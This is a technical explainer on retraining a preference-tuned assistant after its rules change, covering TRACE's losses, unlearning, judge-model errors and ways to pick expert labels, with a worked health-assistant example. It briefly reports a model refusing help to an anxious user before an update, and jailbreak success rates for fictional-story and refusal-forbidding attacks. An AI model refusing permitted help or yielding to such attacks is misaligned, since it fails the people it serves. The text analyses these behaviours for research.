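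$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For an inverted pair, TRACE uses the DPO loss with the answers swapped. The subscripts here still show the old labels, so $y_l$ is the answer that should now win:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{invert}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_l) - \rho_\theta(y_w)]\big)$$

In the pair where a refusal beat advice about sleep, both log-ratios are 0 before training because the two models are identical, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If training then raises the log-ratio of the advice to +10 and lowers that of the refusal to −10, the difference is 20. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 2, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(2) \approx 0.127$.

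A log-ratio of 10 means that the whole answer has become about 22,000 times more probable. In an answer of 200 tokens, this takes an average increase of only about 5% in each token's probability. The loss would also be 0.127 if the log-ratios were −5 and −25, but then the advice would have become less likely too. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant now gives the advice.

In *TRACE*, the code that accompanies the paper, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) set $\beta$ to 0.3, which would bring the loss for the same change down to about 0.002. The ICML abstract of *The Realignment Problem* gives identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an example of the loss for inverted pairs, but the published algorithm uses the DPO formula under the name IPO. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that DPO can overfit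 when preferences are nearly deterministic, and that IPO addresses this weakness. The difference matters here because preferences that follow from a written rule are close to deterministic.

For a punished pair, the loss lowers the probability of both answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{punish}} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\rho_\theta(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

It starts at $2\ln 2 \approx 1.386$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to about 0.627 when both log-ratios reach −10.

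For a retained pair, TRACE measures how far the model has moved from its old behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

For retained pairs, the loss compares the reference model's and the updated model's probabilities for each next token along the old winning answer. The reference model comes first in this formula, whereas it came second in the penalty used with a reward model. The loss therefore grows quickly when the updated model gives a low probability to a token that the reference model rated as likely. Retained pairs only discourage change on their prompts and do not teach their preference again.

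### Suppressing an answer without supplying another

The punishing loss comes from negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method that *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) developed for unlearning. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The usual method was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. It keeps pushing down the probability of an unwanted answer at full strength even after the answer has become very unlikely, and models trained this way soon produce gibberish.

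NPO is the DPO loss without the preferred answer. Its gradient gives an unwanted answer a weight proportional to $\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta(y))$, which shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 54% of its initial value at a log-ratio of −10 and to about 1% at −50. On TOFU, a benchmark for making a model forget facts about invented authors, NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the data, while earlier methods had trouble with a tenth.

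NPO can still damage a model. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 43.7 after NPO. The loss depends only on the probability of the unwanted answer, so a model can also reduce it by making unrelated words more likely. TRACE's retained pairs help prevent this damage. When Sen Sharma and colleagues removed the loss term for these pairs, the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.2 to 64.1, while its agreement with the new rules rose slightly, from 70.7% to 71.5%.

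If an answer becomes less likely, others must become more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, investigated which ones gain. They trained two small Llama models with NPO, collected the finished models' answers, and used intermediate versions to check whether each update had moved the model towards those answers. The updates had done so throughout training. NPO thus steers a model towards particular replacements that nobody specified. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite found that the probability tends to go to alternatives the model already favours.

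When both answers in a pair refuse to discuss anxiety, training the hypothetical assistant to make them less likely is a problem, because it will probably refuse again in different words. Pairs in which both answers recommend herbal cures are easier to deal with, since the assistant may well have other advice to offer.

TRACE can therefore add a corrected answer, $y_c$, which a person or a language model writes under the new rules. The loss then becomes

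$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_c) - \rho_\theta(y_w)]\big)$$

and the old loser plays no further part. The preprint describes experiments with corrections from a language model that no person had checked. Its sample outputs show a likely side effect. An updated model answering a question about hacking labels its remarks "R1" to "R4", and another answer mentions "S15". These are internal codes from the new specification, which mean nothing to a user. The model that wrote the corrections probably saw the codes in its prompt and copied them. Clinicians who check the assistant's 2,000 corrected answers should look for this kind of leakage as well as for bad advice.

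### Giving some conflicts more weight

Training on every bad answer equally can be counterproductive. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) had a Llama 2 model unlearn randomly chosen groups of 32 bad answers. Alignment improved after some groups and worsened after others.

Feng and colleagues' method, U2A (Unlearning to Align), looks for the bad answers that are most useful to unlearn and decides how much weight to give each. It alternates between unlearning the current selection and adjusting the selection to improve a measure of good behaviour. On a Llama 3 model trained for helpfulness, the best versions of U2A did about as well as DPO, but on Llama 2 with safety data they had no clear advantage. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the lack of good examples, because unlearning bad answers does not teach a model which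 answers to give.

TRACE uses a simplified version of U2A's weights. It first assembles a small reference batch of pairs labelled under the new rules. Let $g_J$ be the gradient of the loss on this batch, which is the direction in the model's parameters that increases the loss fastest. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for one conflicting pair. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that pair changes the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, so the loss on the reference batch changes by approximately

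$$\Delta J \approx -\eta\, g_J\cdot g_i$$

The dot product $w_i = g_J\cdot g_i$ therefore estimates how much training on the pair helps with the new rules in general. Suppose the model had only two parameters and $g_J = (2, 1)$. A pair with gradient $(1, 1)$ would get a weight of 3, a pair with $(0, 1)$ a weight of 1, and a pair with $(-1, 0)$ a weight of −2. The final version of TRACE sets negative weights to zero and divides the rest by their sum, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

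TRACE's weights are approximate for two reasons. First, U2A's full formula also accounts for the curvature of the loss, which would require an enormous matrix for a model with billions of parameters. TRACE replaces that matrix with a constant. Second, TRACE calculates the weights only once, before training, although the gradients change as the model learns.

The reference batch has a more obvious weakness. It is described as "gold-standard", but its labels come from the same judge model as the rest. About a third of the batch consists of retained pairs and a third of inverted pairs. For the remainder, TRACE pairs a punished answer with a compliant answer drawn at random from the whole dataset, which need not answer the same prompt. Around 96% of the assistant's compliant answers come from the 94,000 unaffected pairs, so the supposedly correct reply to a question about panic attacks would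 usually concern something unrelated, such as spreadsheets or travel. Even so, the weights seem to help, since agreement on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.7% to 62.8% without them.

The preprint and the conference version combine the losses differently. In the preprint, the weights apply only to punished pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preprint}} = \sum_{\text{inverted}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{invert}} + \sum_{\text{punished}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{punish}} + \alpha\sum_{\text{retained}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

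The conference slides apply them to inverted pairs too:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{slides}} = \sum_{\text{inverted}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invert}} + \sum_{\text{punished}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{punish}} + \alpha\sum_{\text{retained}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how strongly the retained pairs limit changes to the model. A developer should use the later formula rather than the preprint's. In the preprint's algorithm, the absolute weights of all punished pairs add up to 1, while each inverted pair has a weight of 1, so the assistant's 2,000 punished pairs would together count about as much as a single inverted pair. The preprint also keeps negative weights, and a negative weight on a punishing loss makes the forbidden answers more likely.

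The later formula, on the project page for *The Realignment Problem*, makes the weights of all conflicts add up to 1, so the assistant's 6,000 conflicts would have an average weight of 1/6,000. The code sets $\alpha$ to 0.1 regardless of the number of conflicts, so a developer with a much larger or smaller dataset would probably have to adjust $\alpha$. The main scores are identical in both versions, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

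### How close TRACE comes to full retraining

The experiments used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One set of tests took 20,000 preference pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and replaced its 19 categories of harm with a more complicated specification that ranked the categories by importance, added exceptions for educational and therapeutic content, and required answers to acknowledge uncertainty. In one published example, a model refused to help a user with severe anxiety before the update, but suggested breathing exercises and talking to friends afterwards.

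The other set used SynthValueBench, which the researchers built so they would know how each pair should change. They took 20,000 prompts for training and 10,000 for testing from PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one answer that followed the old rules and one that broke them. The rules on financial crime and intellectual property stayed the same. The rule against personal attacks changed to call for blunt criticism when a user asks for it, and the health rule expanded to forbid discussion of alternative medicine. People reviewed 500 of the pairs. These pairs are tidier than ordinary preference data, in which an answer may win for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as style or accuracy.

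The table compares TRACE with U2A and with a model fully retrained using DPO on relabelled data. Apart from the first row, the scores are averages over the three models. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Measure | Before the update | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
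| Agreement with the new rules | – | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| Attacks that succeed by using a fictional story | – | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Attacks that succeed by forbidding refusals | – | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 29.5 |

The agreement scores come from Sen Sharma and colleagues' code page. The preprint reports the same 70.2% for TRACE on SynthValueBench, with 54.7% for U2A and 100% for full retraining. The 100% seems to be true by definition, with the retrained model serving as the standard. The later figure of 73.8% is more informative, because it means that even after full retraining, about a quarter of the answers broke the new rules.

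Only the agreement scores, which differ by 3.6 percentage points, support the preprint's conclusion that TRACE nearly matches full retraining. When people chose the answer that best followed the new rules, they preferred the fully retrained model to TRACE in 68.2% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% on SynthValueBench, where 50% would be parity. Attacks that used a fictional story succeeded more than twice as often against TRACE as against the fully retrained model, although the preprint describes the two models' resistance to attacks as "nearly indistinguishable". U2A resisted the fictional-story attacks slightly better than TRACE did.

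According to the project page, TRACE closes 81.8% of the gap between U2A and full retraining, but that number is the share of comparisons in which people preferred TRACE to U2A. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better estimate of the gap closed, because it converts a win rate $P$ into a difference in scores, $\ln[P/(1-P)]$. People preferred full retraining to U2A in 87.1% of comparisons, a difference of 1.91. TRACE scores 1.50 above U2A and 0.76 below full retraining. These two differences don't add up to exactly 1.91, because real preferences don't fit the formula perfectly, but they suggest that TRACE closes between 60% and 79% of the gap, which is still substantial for a method that needs no new human labels.

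TRACE also reduces general ability. The HellaSwag score fell by about three points, more than the margins of error, and on SynthValueBench the score dropped further, to 77.3. Full retraining caused no such loss. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, hardly changed, so the damage seems limited. Still, the loss contradicts the ICML abstract, which says that TRACE works without degrading general utility.

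A more serious limitation of the comparison with full retraining is that people didn't judge the data again under the new rules. Instead, a program changed the "gold" labels according to GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o also sorted the pairs for TRACE and scored the finished models' agreement. If it misread a rule, both models would learn the misreading and score well for following it. The human comparisons are a more independent check, and they show a larger gap between the two methods than the agreement scores do.

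The amount of data had a clearer effect. Llama-3.1-8B's agreement after TRACE rose from 55.9% using 5,000 pairs to 65.5% using 10,000 and 70.7% using 20,000. The code page compares these results with a baseline called "Naive Oracle DPO", which reached only 52.2% using 20,000 pairs. This comparison is hard to interpret because the page does not explain why the baseline did so much worse than the fully retrained model, which reached 73.8% and also used GPT-4o's labels.

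### How the judge's mistakes add up

Suppose the judge model correctly judges 97% of the assistant's old winning answers. It flags 5,820 of the 6,000 pairs in which the winner breaks the new rules and misses 180. But it also wrongly flags 2,820 (3%) of the 94,000 unaffected pairs, so almost a third of the 8,640 flagged pairs are false alarms.

The judge can also be wrong about the losing answer. The table's figures depend on the assumptions that the judge is 97% accurate on losing answers too, that its errors on the two answers in a pair are independent, and that both answers in every unaffected pair comply with the new rules.

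| What should happen to the pair | Number of pairs | Inverted | Punished | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | 4,000 | 3,764 | 116 | 120 |
| Punish | 2,000 | 58 | 1,882 | 60 |
| Retain | 94,000 | 2,735 | 85 | 91,180 |

TRACE would invert 6,557 pairs, and only 57% of them correctly. Most of the mistakes would come from unaffected topics, such as spreadsheets or travel, where the model would learn to prefer the worse answer. The punished group would have a much lower error rate, since an unaffected pair enters it only if the judge is wrong about both answers.

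If the judge were 99% accurate, about 14% of its flags would be wrong, and at 90% accuracy, about 64% would be. The safeguard tests described earlier suggest that 97% accuracy may be optimistic for a newly drawn boundary, since SingGuard caught only 57% of newly forbidden content.

Filtering the pairs by topic before the judge checks them can prevent most of the false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of the pairs concern health and include all 6,000 conflicts. If the judge checks only those, it will wrongly flag 120 pairs instead of 2,820, and 2% of its flags will be false. The filter has to be broad, because any conflict it leaves out will stay in the data.

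Sen Sharma and colleagues tested how well TRACE handles errors by flipping some labels from the sorting stage. Agreement fell from 70.2% to 67.4% with 10% of labels flipped and to 61.5% with 20% flipped. TRACE still did better than U2A with clean labels, and it lost less than full retraining, which fell from 73.8% to 62.4%. These results are reassuring about scattered mistakes, but a real judge is more likely to repeat the same mistake, for example by treating every mention of chamomile tea as an alternative remedy. The model could then learn that mistake as if it were a rule.

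Some versions of DPO are designed for unreliable labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved that the possible shortfall of their method grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of flipped labels. With 3% flipped, the possible shortfall is about 6% larger than with clean labels. With a third flipped, as among the assistant's flagged pairs, it is about three times as large. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead builds uncertainty about the preferences into the loss. Neither method can detect that the judge has misinterpreted the rule on remedies.

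Human labels can reveal a consistent mistake of this kind. Xia and colleagues have people label a small sample that the judge has labelled too, and use the difference to correct the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{judge, all pairs}} - \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge, sample}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{human, sample}}\big)$$

The method measures how much the judge's labels raise or lower the loss on the sample, then subtracts that error from the loss on the full dataset. If the sample has a different mix of answers from the full dataset, the method also reweights the sample's answers to match. In tests on summaries, dialogue and film reviews, the results came close to those of training entirely on clean labels. Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing a few human labels into the judge's data generally does not remove the bias.

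For the assistant, the most direct solution is to have people check the 8,640 flagged pairs before training. This takes 8.6% of the work of judging the whole dataset and costs $86,400 instead of $1 million at the assumed clinician's rate. If the checkers are accurate, they remove all 2,820 false alarms and correct the pairs that the judge put in the wrong group.

The 180 missed conflicts would remain among the retained pairs, and training on them would encourage the assistant's old behaviour. A random sample of 1,000 retained pairs would contain only about two of them. If 10,000 of the original pairs concern health, a random sample of 1,000 retained health pairs would contain about 44.

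## Collecting a few expert labels where they matter most

With a health filter and a judge model that is 97% accurate, the invented assistant's developer would have 5,940 flagged pairs. Having a clinician check each one would cost $59,400, and about 98% of the checks would confirm that the old winner breaks the new rules. People without clinical training can recognise a plain refusal, so clinicians are most useful on the cases the judge gets wrong and those that show exactly where the new rule's boundary lies. Active learning is a set of methods for finding such cases before anyone has labelled them.

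### How to choose the cases

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists the classic strategies, which include uncertainty sampling and query-by-committee. Uncertainty sampling sends people the cases about which a model is least certain. Suppose the judge votes 32 times on whether an answer complies, and $p$ is the share of votes for "complies". The entropy of the vote measures its uncertainty:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

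A 16–16 split gives the maximum $H$ of 1 bit, and a 31–1 split gives 0.2 bits. The developer would rank the answers by $H$ and send the top few hundred to clinicians.

An expert label can add little even when the model's estimate is very uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a model that estimates how far one answer leads another, with a margin of error. Suppose the lead is between 1 and 5 points in one pair and between −0.5 and 0.7 in another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear. Either answer could be ahead in the second pair, so a label is more useful there. Zhao and Jun's design objective therefore divides a pair's uncertainty by the size of its lead. Using the width and midpoint of each range, the first pair scores 4/3, or about 1.3, and the second 1.2/0.1, or 12.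 Their methods made better use of labels than earlier methods on real and synthetic preference data.

Labelling close comparisons of general quality can be a waste, because it hardly matters which of two equally good answers is preferred. Close cases matter more when judging whether an answer complies with a rule, because a narrow violation still counts as one.

In query-by-committee, several judge models assess each answer, and people decide the cases on which the models disagree. Like uncertainty sampling, this fails when the models share a mistake. If they all wrongly treat chamomile tea as an alternative remedy, the vote will be unanimous and no clinician will see the answer.

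Both strategies can also select hundreds of near-copies of one question. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, avoid this by comparing how different pairs would change the model. For each pair, let $g$ be the difference between the gradients of the two answers' DPO rewards. Their method chooses the pair with the highest value of

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

where the matrix $V$ accumulates $gg^\top$ for the pairs already chosen. Suppose a model has two parameters and $V$ starts as the identity matrix. Pairs with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both score 1. Once the developer has chosen the first, another pair with gradient $(1,0)$ scores only 0.71, while $(0,1)$ still scores 1. The next label therefore goes to something new. Gradients for a real model are enormous, so Lin and colleagues calculate them for LoRA's small set of added weights and compress each to about 8,000 numbers.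 They also scale the gradients to equal length, because the method would otherwise favour short answers.

Pinterest has a simpler way of finding unfamiliar cases for the reference set that its content moderation experts label. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate how likely an item is to belong to the existing set. They send the experts the items with low scores, because the set contains few similar ones.

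When Pinterest's rules change, the experts relabel this reference set. Comparing the old and new labels shows which kinds of content have changed category, before Pinterest adjusts any prompt or retrains any reviewer. A developer revising a specification should start with a small comparison like this rather than with uncertainty scores, which come from a model that may have misread the new rule.

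### A selection rule based on disagreement

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for disagreement between a judge model's labels and a reward model trained on those same labels. If most of the labels are right, the reward model learns the patterns behind them and gives poor scores to labels that break the patterns. For each pair, let

$$\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

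where $y_w$ is the answer that the judge preferred. A high $\Delta$ means that the reward model agrees with the judge, and a negative $\Delta$ means that it favours the other answer. The procedure is as follows.

1. Have the judge label every pair, and train a reward model on the labels.
2. Calculate $\Delta$ for each pair and rank the pairs from highest to lowest.
3. Find the two bends in the ranked curve. Labels above the upper bend, the "elbow", are mostly right. Labels below the lower bend, the "knee", are often wrong.
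4. Swap the winner and loser in pairs with extremely negative values. If the elbow is at $\Delta = 3$, these are the pairs below −3.
5. Starting from that cut-off, have people judge pairs until the budget for the round runs out.
6. Build a new training set from the human-judged pairs, each repeated several times, and the machine-labelled pairs that rank well above the knee.
7. Train a new reward model on this set and return to step 2. When the budget is spent, use the last reward model to label the whole dataset.

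Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4o's labels gave an accuracy of 74.7% against human preferences. Adding human labels for 6% of the data raised it to 89.6%. On the TL;DR summaries, adding human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting HH-RLHF labels with DPO. The model trained with targeted human labels beat its starting version in 58.1% of comparisons. A model trained with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs did so in 52.5%, and one trained entirely on human labels in 55.7%. They attribute the advantage over full human labelling to their removal of noisy pairs.

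Without step 6 (the repetition and the removal of doubtful pairs), accuracy after five rounds was 75.8% instead of 87.7%, because the few corrections had little influence among so many uncorrected labels.

A developer with new rules should change step 4 so that a person checks the pairs the reward model marks as mistakes, rather than swapping them automatically. Only 4% of the invented assistant's verdicts reverse, so a reward model trained mostly on unaffected pairs may mark a correct reversal as a mistake, and swapping that pair would restore the old rule. The procedure also can't detect a consistent misreading of the specification, because the reward model would learn the misreading and agree with the judge.

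### Google's ad-safety classifiers

In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe how Google Ads chooses examples near a boundary. Google needs classifiers that recognise unsafe or misleading advertisements, but the rules and the advertisements keep changing.

First, a language model uses a description of the target, such as clickbait, to assign rough labels to a large collection of ads. It misses many of the real cases, which make up less than 1% of the ads that Google normally handles.

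The system then groups the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and does the same for those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two categories. Within each overlap, the system finds the pairs of ads that are most alike but have opposite labels, and sends them to experts to label. If there are too many pairs for the budget, it gives priority to those that cover more of the range of ads.

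The system randomly divides the experts' labels into two sets, one for fine-tuning the model and one for measuring how well the model agrees with the experts. The process repeats with the updated model until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

Google measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. This correction matters a lot when one category is rare. Suppose an expert marks 5 of 100 ads as clickbait and a model marks none. They agree on 95 ads, but the agreement expected by chance is also $0.05\times 0 + 0.95\times 1 = 0.95$, so kappa is 0, reflecting the model's failure to identify any of the clickbait.

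Now suppose the sample is more balanced, and the expert and the model each mark 40 of 100 ads as clickbait. They agree on 28 clickbait ads and 48 benign ones, which gives $p_o = 0.76$. Chance agreement is $0.4\times 0.4 + 0.6\times 0.6 = 0.52$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.76-0.52}{1-0.52} = 0.5$$

The raw agreement is lower than in the first case, but this model is far more useful.

Krause and Chang tested two sizes of Gemini Nano, a small language model, on an easier and a harder task. They compared training on crowdsourced labels with training on the experts' labels.

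| Measure | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-labelled ads for training | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Expert-labelled ads for training | 400–450 | About 250 |
| Expert-labelled ads for evaluation | About 250 | About 150 |
| Kappa of the 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd → expert labels | .24 → .25 | .13 → .13 |
| Kappa of the 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd → expert labels | .36 → .56 | .23 → .38 |
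| Kappa between crowd labels and experts | .59 | .41 |
| Kappa between experts | .81 | .78 |

The larger model improved by 55–65% with a few hundred expert labels, while the smaller one gained almost nothing. Even the larger model agreed with the experts much less than they agreed with one another. If both sides mark 40% of ads as clickbait, a kappa of .56 means agreement on about 79% of ads, and .81 means about 91%.

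The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from careful selection, because the expert labels were also more accurate than the crowd's, and about 40% of the selected ads were positive examples, compared with 5% in the crowdsourced data. Training a model on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have separated these effects, but Krause and Chang don't report doing this. In their experience, labels need a kappa above .8 to outperform crowdsourced data reliably.

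The experts also had more to label than the training examples. Including the evaluation sets, they labelled roughly 400 to 700 ads per task, and pairs of experts rated the examples. The number of training examples fell by a factor of about 220 to 400. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no kappa scores.

These models only classify ads. A similar process could train a judge or safeguard to distinguish self-help from treatment, but it would not teach the invented assistant to write good guidance.

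### OpenAI's update on sensitive conversations

OpenAI gave experts a broader role when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October 2025 and compared the updated model with the 15 August version. It also made some existing goals in its Model Spec more explicit, such as supporting users' real-world relationships and not affirming delusions.

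OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process. The company defines the possible harms, begins to measure them, and has outside experts review its definitions and rules. It then trains the model further and changes the product, measures the results, and repeats the work where necessary. It also writes detailed guides to good and bad answers, which it uses to both train and test the model.

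More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal answers, which can teach a model what to say when all its existing answers are poor. Others analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of answers from different models or advised on the general approach.

Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI doesn't report kappa, but if half of the answers were undesirable, it would be .42 to .54. That is far below the .8 that Google considers necessary for its own task. A developer working on mental health should therefore collect several opinions on difficult answers and have the clinicians discuss their disagreements.

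OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results before and after the update. Each content score is the share of answers that a grading model did not flag as unsafe.

| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | .273 | .926 |
| Emotional reliance | .507 | .976 |
| Self-harm, intent | .874 | .933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | .805 | .890 |
| Non-violent hate | .800 | .853 |
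| Threatening hate | .780 | .791 |
| Threatening harassment | .653 | .706 |
| Personal data | .876 | .908 |
| Exploitative sexual content | .785 | .910 |
| Sexual content involving minors | .906 | .959 |
| Extremism | .933 | .925 |
| Non-violent illicit activity | .720 | .800 |
| Violent illicit activity | .782 | .834 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | .46 | .44 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | .49 | .52 |

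The two largest gains are in mental health and emotional reliance, the two new tests. OpenAI built the content tests around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers, so the old model's scores were bound to be low. Suppose two models each fail in a random 10% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only from the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good overall.

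Estimates from real use avoid most of this problem. On the mental health test, the failure rate fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, but OpenAI estimates a reduction of 65% in actual conversations. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 95% on the test and about 80% in use. Clinicians also found 39% fewer undesired answers for mental health, 52% fewer for self-harm and 42% fewer for emotional reliance, although they compared the update with the older GPT-4o. The improvement therefore seems real, but smaller in use than on the tests.

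Most other behaviour stayed the same or improved. The model was slightly better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) in all four categories tested. Scores on two of the six image tests fell by half a percentage point or less. The drop in the extremism score is also small, and OpenAI doesn't say how many examples that test contained. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, so chance could account for about one percentage point in each score. The two-point fall in accuracy and three-point rise in hallucinations are large enough to investigate before a release.

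OpenAI doesn't say how many labels or ideal answers it used for training, or separate the clinicians' contribution from the effects of other training. The update is good evidence that a developer can improve a model's behaviour on a sensitive topic with expert help, but not that a few hundred labels are enough.

### When random choice does as well

Selecting examples takes computing time, and for general preference training it sometimes achieves nothing. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied online DPO, in which a model produces new answers throughout training and a judge labels some of them. Their method selected the prompts for which the model's answers were least predictable, then pairs of answers with a large difference in DPO reward. They compared this with choosing the same number of pairs at random, using models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

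Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. In one test of harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version in 85.1% of comparisons after random selection, but only 66.4% after active selection. Each cycle of selection and training also took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's new answers were already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

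Active selection did help when training was unstable. With a weak reward model as the judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average score on general benchmarks by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for active selection. A few collapsed runs accounted for most of this difference. In a collapse with another judge, the model eventually produced only empty answers, even as its measured win rate rose above 70%. The experiments tested only one active selection method, so they don't rule out gains from a better one.

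In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did find a better one. They had 30 language models answer each prompt and used a group of small reward models to predict the answers' quality, with the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. A selection rule then chose two answers, and a language model judged which was better. They trained a model on each dataset with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks.

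| How the two answers were chosen | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 |
| Random draws of a likely good and a likely bad answer (DRTS) | +0.127 |

With either of the last two methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better results than 60,000 chosen at random. Active selection helped less with training a reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results from the complete dataset. Random selection did well on that task, probably because it provided variety.

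The two studies have different goals, which explains why these results seem to conflict with Zhao and Jun's preference for near-ties. Zhao and Jun want to predict the winner of every pair, including close ones. DPO is meant to change what a model writes, and a clear contrast between a good and a bad answer gives a less noisy training signal. The invented assistant's developer should use both ideas, by having clinicians judge borderline answers to establish what complies and by building training pairs that contrast sound advice with a plain refusal.

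Variety among the answers also matters. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, generated up to 128 answers per prompt and chose two for comparison. They favoured answers that were similar to the rest, which tends to indicate quality, but different from each other. On one dataset, the model trained on these pairs beat its starting version in 60.3% of comparisons, against 57–58% with random pairs. Without the requirement that the two answers differ, the figure was 55.3%, lower than with random pairs.

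*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) claims the largest saving in labels, matching the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Its method updates the reward model and the main model after every batch of 64 prompts, adds a small positive amount to each training signal to prevent collapse, and uses uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. The saving comes from all these changes together, so choosing which answers to compare accounts for only part of it. A reward model simulated the human choices, and real people may be less consistent. The paper also estimates a 1,000-fold saving, but this is an extrapolation to a million labels.

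None of these studies of preference pairs tested a change of rules. Selecting which pairs to label has an extra advantage in a revision, because most of the old data is irrelevant to the change. Only 6% of the invented assistant's pairs are affected, so a random sample of 500 from the whole dataset would contain about 30 affected pairs. A random sample of 500 from the 10,000 health pairs would contain about 300. A simple topic filter therefore gives the experts ten times as many affected pairs to label, before the developer tries anything more sophisticated.

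### Expert labels for the invented assistant

The developer could begin with 600 answers from the health pairs, choosing 200 of them at random to estimate the judge model's accuracy on ordinary health answers. If the judge is right on about 97% of the 200, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points. This sample has to be random because a test made entirely of hard cases would underestimate the judge, just as OpenAI's tests underestimated its old model.

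The other 400 answers would come from Google's method, in two rounds of 100 neighbouring pairs. One pair might contain an answer that includes chamomile tea in a bedtime routine, which the judge accepts, and another that recommends it for anxiety, which the judge rejects. Two clinicians would independently assess each of the 600 answers. If they agree on 75%, a third clinician would settle the 150 disagreements. At the rates assumed earlier, the 1,350 judgements would cost $13,500 and take about 110 hours.

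The developer should examine the disagreements from the first round before paying for the second. Tian and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign that the rules are ambiguous or the reviewers need better training. If the clinicians are divided over chamomile tea, the developer should rewrite the rule. If they agree with each other but differ from the judge, the developer can use their labels to correct the judge.

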